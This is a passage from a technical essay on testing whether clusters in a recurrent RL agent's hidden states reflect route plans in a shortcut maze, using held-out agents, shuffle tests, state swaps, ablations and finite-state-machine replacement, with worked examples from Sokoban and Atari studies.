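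In one early response, Das and Mozer built a clustering step into a recurrent network so that discrete states would form during training. They assumed that the task requires a finite set of states and that the network's actual state is one of these plus noise. This works well if the aim is to get a state machine, and Kolen accepts that use, since the engineer discards the network afterwards. But because the clustering is built into training, the result doesn't show that an ordinary recurrent layer has discrete states.

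*First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* describes ordinary trained networks that learned simple grammars from short strings. The networks behaved like finite state machines and often classified every test string correctly, including strings of up to 1,000 symbols. That accuracy would be hard to explain if small differences in activity kept growing over so many steps and changed the output.

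Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, treat it as well established that a recurrent network can reliably represent the states of a finite state machine as regions of its activation space. They also show that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite state machine can process, and any finite set of clusters only approximates the internal states of such a network.

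*Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, extracts machines by dividing up the network's functional behaviour. This comes closer to Kolen's definition, as does merging clusters that lead to the same future outputs. The objection is therefore strong against clusters based only on distance, but much weaker if the clusters also predict what the network will do.

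For the maze, a simple check is to predict the agent's next few actions from the cluster and the current observation, then again with the full activity vector added. If the vector improves the prediction a lot, the cluster combines states that the network treats differently. To test for the divergence in Kolen's example, the analyst can feed the same recorded observations to two copies of the recurrent layer whose initial states are 0.01 apart. If the agent reliably reaches the goal from many starts, the two copies' states will probably move closer together.

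### Fixing the choices before the test

The best protection is to make the choices on one set of episodes and agents and test them on another. With 50 starts, the analyst could explore 25 and set aside the rest for testing. The open and closed runs from one start belong in the same half because they begin identically.

New agents are even more useful, because settings tuned on one network may suit only that network. With 20 agents, the analyst could explore ten and then write down the UMAP settings, $k$, the labels and the measure of agreement before opening the recordings of the other ten. Each new agent needs its own UMAP embedding and clusters. Held-out data works here, unlike in the bell-curve example, because the routes come from the log and are not used to form the clusters.

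Shuffling the routes among whole episodes then shows how much agreement chance can produce. *Inference for Dependent Data with Learned Clusters* (2021) describes the same logic in economics, where researchers keep each person's time periods together because only different people are independent. The shuffle should include only open episodes.

If the analyst has already searched all 135 pictures on the same episodes, the shuffle test can correct for that search. For each shuffle, the analyst computes the adjusted Rand index for all 135 pictures and keeps the highest. The best real picture counts as evidence only if its index is higher than nearly all of these maxima. A thousand shuffles require 135,000 small tables, but this is quick because UMAP and k-means don't use the routes and so don't have to run again.

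If an agent takes the long way in only one of 50 open episodes, there are 50 ways to shuffle the route labels, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.02. With two such episodes there are 1,225 ways, and the minimum drops to about 0.0008. Shuffling across all episodes also breaks the link between the route and the starting position, so a network that only remembers where it started would pass the test. Shuffling only among episodes with nearby starts reduces this problem.

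Whatever the result, readers need to see the agreement for every $k$, `n_neighbors` value and seed, which a grid can show in little space. If the routes separate at $k=4$ but not at 5 or 6, or with only two of five seeds, the published picture would be hard to trust. A separation that appears with every seed and at every $k$ from 4 upward is much more convincing. The report should also count the agents that show the separation instead of saying it appears "often". If 14 of 20 agents show it, the share among all agents trained this way could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

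The cluster names need a separate test, because an analyst who knows the routes will tend to see them in the clusters. Someone who has not seen the routes can name the clusters using only the agent's positions, headings and views up to each time step. For each agent, this person also guesses which of the clusters below the corridor belongs to shortcut runs. If there are two clusters to choose from, random guessing would be right for at least nine of ten agents only about 1% of the time. Mixing in clusters from untrained networks shows how readily the person sees a strategy where the agent has learned none.

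A good score doesn't prove that the clusters reflect a plan, because the person may only have noticed which cluster lies closer to the gap. The written names help check for this. If the blind description is "left half of the maze, facing up", the cluster should keep that name until a comparison at matched positions justifies a name that refers to a plan.

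## Testing whether the network uses the difference between clusters

An analyst may be able to read the route from the recurrent layer at every step of the shared approach even if that information has no effect on the agent's behaviour. The next layer multiplies the 64 activations by learned weights, and a difference between two states affects the action only if it changes the result. Suppose the log-odds of turning towards the gap, as opposed to moving forward, are $w\cdot h_t$ plus a constant, where $w$ has magnitude 10. If the average states for the two routes are 1.5 apart but the difference is at right angles to $w$, the log-odds are the same on both routes. A difference of 0.2 in the direction of $w$ raises the log-odds by 2, which increases a probability of 0.50 to 0.88. The separation score would still be higher for the first difference.

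In the maze network, the value estimate could easily be a source of such unused information, since training may make the internal states differ between routes in a way that improves the estimate but doesn't affect what the agent does.

For example, *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studied language models that act as agents. The researchers copied activity from one prompt to another and measured how far this changed the model's next command. A single direction in activation space, estimated from the commands, reproduced most of the change. The directions from which the researchers could read a file's state reproduced at most 2% of it.

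Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report similar evidence from a recurrent agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained linear probes on the network's activity, then edited the activity to change each probe's prediction and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. The F1 score in the table measures how well a probe predicts, and 100 is perfect.

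| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Action changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86 | 49% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72 | 7% |
| Next box | 74 | 6% |
| Next target | 54 | 5% |

The next box is nearly as easy to predict as a box's direction, but editing it had about a ninth of the effect. This doesn't prove that the network ignores the other three, because the analyst may have changed the wrong part of the activity. When Taufeeque and colleagues returned to the same network in 2025, they edited whole channels instead of probe directions. By a more lenient measure, which counts a change to any other direction as a success, editing the agent's planned movements worked in 53% of cases with channels, compared with 21% with the probe.

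### Swapping one hidden state for another

An intervention changes the network's activity and leaves everything else the same, so any difference in what the agent does next must come from that change. In the maze, the most direct intervention is to replace the network's internal state during a run on one route with its internal state from a run on the other.

The analyst picks a pre-entrance step from an open episode as the recipient. The donor is a pre-shortcut step from another open episode of the same frozen network, matched on position, heading and all 36 inputs. The analyst restores the simulation at the recipient's step and replaces its hidden state before either branch receives it. The agent then continues from the recipient's position under its own policy:

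$$h_{t+1}=f(h_t^{\text{donor}},\,o_{t+1})$$

The analyst records which route it takes. Closed episodes are no use here because they leave only one route.

If the agent samples its actions, some runs will change route even without a swap. To account for this, the analyst can run, say, 50 continuations from each recipient with its own state and 50 with the donor's. If shortcut use rises from 10% to 70%, the swap accounts for the 60-percentage-point difference. With 40 recipients this makes 4,000 runs, but the uncertainty depends mainly on the 40 recipients and the episodes they come from, so error estimates should resample whole episodes.

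The reverse swap, from pre-entrance donors to pre-shortcut recipients, is also worth trying. It may work less well, because once the gap is in view, the observation alone may be enough to send the agent through it.

Wijmans and colleagues did a comparable transplant between blind agents with LSTM memories. After one agent had navigated from a start to a target, they put its memory into a second blind agent and gave it the same journey. The second agent did much better than without the transplant, and it took shortcuts instead of repeating the first agent's detours. The memory therefore contained spatial information that an agent could use, not just a record of movements to replay.

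Liu and Borisyuk report no intervention on their agents' recurrent activity, though they suggest ablating units with strong individual representations as future work. Prescribed trajectories, which make an agent repeat another agent's actions, can't replace such an intervention because the network's activity doesn't influence the actions during them.

### Controls for the swap

Replacing an agent's internal state with any other state might disturb the agent enough to change its route. To measure this effect, the analyst also needs donors from the recipient's own cluster and route, matched to the recipient as closely as the other donors are. If the clusters don't line up perfectly with the routes, a donor can share the recipient's cluster, its route, both or neither, and comparing the results for all four kinds helps to interpret each one.

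| Donor's cluster | Donor's route | What frequent route changes would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Almost any disturbance changes the route |
| Same | Other | The state affects the route in a way the clusters miss |
| Other | Same | The clusters differ in something that affects the route, but they don't match the routes |
| Other | Other | The state affects the route, if same-route donors rarely do |

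A second control adds a random vector with the same length as the difference between donor and recipient. This test is easy to pass on its own, because a random vector in 64 dimensions typically has about an eighth of its length along any given direction, so it barely changes the state along the few directions that the actor depends on. A stricter control instead adds the difference between two matched states from the same route, scaled to the same length.

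The control also needs more than one random vector. Bush and colleagues used five random sets of vectors as a control in the Sokoban experiment described below. In one condition, these sets succeeded in 28% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than two thirds of levels. An analyst who drew only that set would have greatly overestimated how often random vectors succeed.

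The altered state should also be one that the network could reach. The network did reach the donor's state, but the states that follow the swap may be unlike any in the recording. The analyst can measure the distance from each of the next ten states to its nearest recorded neighbour, and compare this with the usual distance between states from different episodes. This check matters even more for added vectors, which can push a unit to 1.3, for example, although a GRU's activations always stay between −1 and 1.

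None of these controls shows what the swap transferred. Replacing a whole state can carry over several properties at once, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out for looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. In the maze, a donor's state may include where the run began, how long it has lasted, and whether the gap has been in view. If all the donors have seen the gap and none of the recipients have, the swap may simply give the agent a memory of an open shortcut. The analyst can check this with donors that saw the gap but went the long way. If they change the recipient's route just as often, the memory of the gap explains the effect, and the swap gives no evidence that the donor had already chosen a route.

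### What the possible results would mean

The result would be clearest if donor states from the other route often changed the agent's route, the controls rarely did, and the agent still reached the goal in a normal number of steps. This would mean that the recurrent state helps cause the choice. How far ahead it affects the choice depends on when the swap works. If the swap works only on the last step before the routes split, the state may contain nothing more than the next action.

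In the Sokoban network, some channels represent only the agent's next move, and editing them changed that move in about 99% of cases, more often than editing the channels that contain the plan. In the maze, a swap might also affect only the next move. To distinguish this from a change to the plan, the analyst can make the agent carry out the recipient's original next five actions after the swap, then let it continue freely. If the route still changes, the effect must have lasted in memory for those five steps.

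If donors from the same route change the agent's choice as often as donors from the other route, the choice is probably easy to disturb. This could happen at starting positions from which the two routes are almost equally long. If the agent wanders or gets stuck after a swap, the test provides little evidence about routes, because the altered state has damaged the agent's ability to navigate.

If the agent's route doesn't change, the actor may not use the difference, or new observations may overwrite the change before the routes split. In the 2024 Sokoban study, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it once the researchers stopped intervening. The analyst can therefore add the average difference between matched pre-shortcut and pre-entrance states at every step until the routes split. If the agent still keeps to its route, that is much stronger evidence that it doesn't use this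 difference.

### Planning in recurrent Sokoban agents

The existing experiment closest to the proposed swap is by Bush and colleagues, who made an agent take a longer route. Their network has three recurrent (LSTM) layers, each of which runs three times per move. Its memory has a separate set of 32 values for each square of the board, so the researchers could change the plan for one square at a time.

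They designed levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short path. They had trained probes to predict whether the agent would step onto each square, and from which direction. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's memory at the squares on the short path. They also added a direction vector at the first square of the long path until the agent had moved onto it. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long path. In a second set of levels, they used the same method to make the agent push a box along a longer route.

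| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The 200 levels of each type came from only 25 designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions. The results for the agent's path are strong evidence that the network uses this information. The researchers specified only the first square of the long path, so the network had to work out the rest. In the examples they show, the plan the probes decoded also switched to the long path.

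This intervention is stronger than a single swap because it marks the short path as closed throughout the episode. It also depends on a memory laid out like the board. The maze agent's 64 units aren't laid out like that, so an analyst can't edit its plan for one location and would have to look for a direction that affects the whole route.

### Ablating units

Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero. In the maze, the landmark-sensitive units are the obvious ones to ablate because they contributed most to the separation between routes. If the agent then took the shortcut less often but still did well in closed episodes, these units would matter for taking the shortcut. The control is to ablate the same number of other units with similar variance. Setting an activation to zero can also push it far outside its normal range, as it would for a unit that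 normally stays between 0.6 and 0.8. Replacing the activation with the unit's average would disturb the network less.

An ordinary ablation removes both what a unit remembers and what it receives from the current observation. To remove only the memory, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from its latest input. Clearing the 59 channels that carry the planned paths reduced the share of solved levels by 58%, while clearing the 37 other channels reduced it by 11%. Because the first group was larger, they also cleared a random 37 of the path channels, which still reduced the share by 41%. The maze analyst can do the same by setting chosen entries of $h_{t-1}$ to zero before the layer computes $h_t$. If shortcut use survives this but not an ordinary ablation, the agent needs those units for its current observation rather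 than for memory.

In earlier work, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020, *How Do You Act?*) combined ablation with UMAP on a network without a recurrent layer. They trained agents to balance or swing up a pole or pendulum, then set blocks of 5% to 90% of a layer's units to zero. Removing 30% of the first layer had no effect on the balancing task, and some ablations of that size improved performance in the swing-up tasks. An ablation with no effect doesn't show that the missing units carried no information, because other units may duplicate what they represent.

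In the intact agents, UMAP plots of the layer's activity showed distinct patterns for the stages of an episode, and ablations that distorted these patterns led to failure. This doesn't show that the distortion caused the failure, because an agent that drops its pole receives different observations, which would change the plot even if the patterns played no part in controlling the pole.

### Shifting a whole layer

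A much cruder change can also redirect an agent. Experiments in 2026 used an agent with a non-recurrent convolutional network that had learned to collect blue, green and red keys in that order, then a gem. The test maze was a cross with no locks and one item in each arm, so the agent could go straight to any of them. Without any change to its activations, it went to the blue key first in 93% of runs. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one late layer sent it to the green key in 94% of runs, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%.

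The activations in this layer normally rise as the agent collects items, so the positive offset may imitate a later stage of the game. This fits the switch to green but doesn't explain why a negative offset favours red. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 sent the agent to the red key in 75% of runs. An offset can thus have a large and repeatable effect without showing which quantity the network normally uses to choose a target.

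Interventions give better evidence when they set activity to values within the network's normal range. Zero is within that range, and when the experimenters set the activity to zero in the regions for three of the arms, the agent went to the remaining arm in every test. But when they changed single channels at one location, most of the successful changes needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Because this network has no memory and receives an image of the whole maze, these results are not direct evidence about whether a recurrent layer stores a route.

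### Running a state machine in place of the network

Swaps and ablations test particular differences between clusters. Replacement is a stricter test that covers the whole partition. If the clusters capture what the agent needs to remember, the agent should behave the same way when its memory contains only the current cluster's label.

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, ran such a test on agents with a GRU layer. They recorded the hidden states and trained a separate small network to compress each state into a code made up of −1s, 0s and 1s, then reconstruct the state from that code. They compressed the observations in the same way and inserted both compressors into the original agent, so that its memory had to pass through the code at every step. Where this harmed performance, they trained the altered agent further to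 match the original's action probabilities.

Each distinct code that occurred became a state in a Moore machine, a finite state machine that assigns an action to each state. A transition table gave the next state for each combination of state and observation. A standard algorithm then merged equivalent states. The researchers ran the machine in six Atari games and compared its score with the original network's. The ranges in the table cover four code sizes.

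| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The losses came from rare moments that the codes reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board, but the machine never pressed it and ran out of time. A cluster plot would barely have shown a problem that affects so few time steps.

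Before the extra training, the altered agent scored only 25 to 85 in Breakout, so its final score depends largely on what it learned after the researchers inserted the codes. In Freeway and Bowling, the scores matched without extra training, which is better evidence about the original networks than the Breakout result.

For the maze, the analyst can test k-means clusters without training anything. Simply replacing $h_t$ with its cluster's average would leave the actor with four possible inputs when $k=4$, too few to steer by. It is better to replace only the memory from the previous step:

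$$h_t=f(\mu_{c(t-1)},\,o_t)$$

Here $c(t-1)$ is the cluster of the previous state, and $\mu$ is the average of that cluster's states in the full 64 dimensions. The network still receives the current observation as usual. If the clusters come from a UMAP embedding, you can assign each new state to the cluster of the nearest recorded state in activation space.

The comparison should treat each starting position separately, because two agents that each take the shortcut half the time may do so from different places. It should also include an agent with $k=1$, whose memory never changes. If that agent takes the same routes, the current observation is enough and the clusters add nothing. Koul and colleagues found this in Pong, where a given observation always led to the same state, whatever the previous state. Grouping states only by region of the maze gives another useful baseline, since it shows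 how much of the result depends on remembering a rough location.

### Why a successful machine is not the only one

A plot of the clusters can look tidy even if they leave out information the agent needs. A replacement test removes that information from the network's state, and the resulting mistakes can build up over the episode. The test also answers part of Kolen's objection, because it evaluates the clusters by what the agent does later rather than by how close together the states are.

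But many different partitions can pass. Splitting one of a machine's states into two copies with the same action and successors doesn't change its behavior. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) extracted two machines for Breakout using different code sizes. One had 2,479 states and the other 1,659, and both scored 404. Merging equivalent states reduced them to different sizes, 8 and 11 states, without changing the score.

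Merging can also make a machine harder to understand. In the merged Pong machine, game situations that look different to a person led to the same state. Danesh and colleagues therefore kept the original states and simplified only the diagram, by collapsing sequences in which each state had only one possible next state. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

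One Pong machine reached a decision point once per round, and the branch it took depended on tiny differences in the ball's starting position between even and odd rounds. When the researchers removed all the branches but one, the machine still scored the maximum of 21, so the decision did not improve its score, even though the observation determined which sequence of moves followed. A second Pong machine, extracted with a smaller code, had no decision points and also scored 21.

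In all seven Atari games studied, the researchers could remove every decision point without lowering the score. The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of moves was enough. In Lunar Lander, where conditions vary, 184 and 230 decision points remained in the two machines. The shortcut maze has random starts and a shortcut that is sometimes closed, so an agent can't rely on one fixed sequence there either.

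Danesh and colleagues compare the unnecessary branches to a driver who chooses between two equally good roads by checking whether the temperature is odd or even. A maze agent could make a similarly arbitrary choice from starts where the two routes are about the same length. A state swap would then change its route, and the clusters would correctly identify a cause of the choice, even though neither route is meaningfully shorter. To find such cases, the analyst can force the agent onto each route from the same start and compare the number of steps to the goal.
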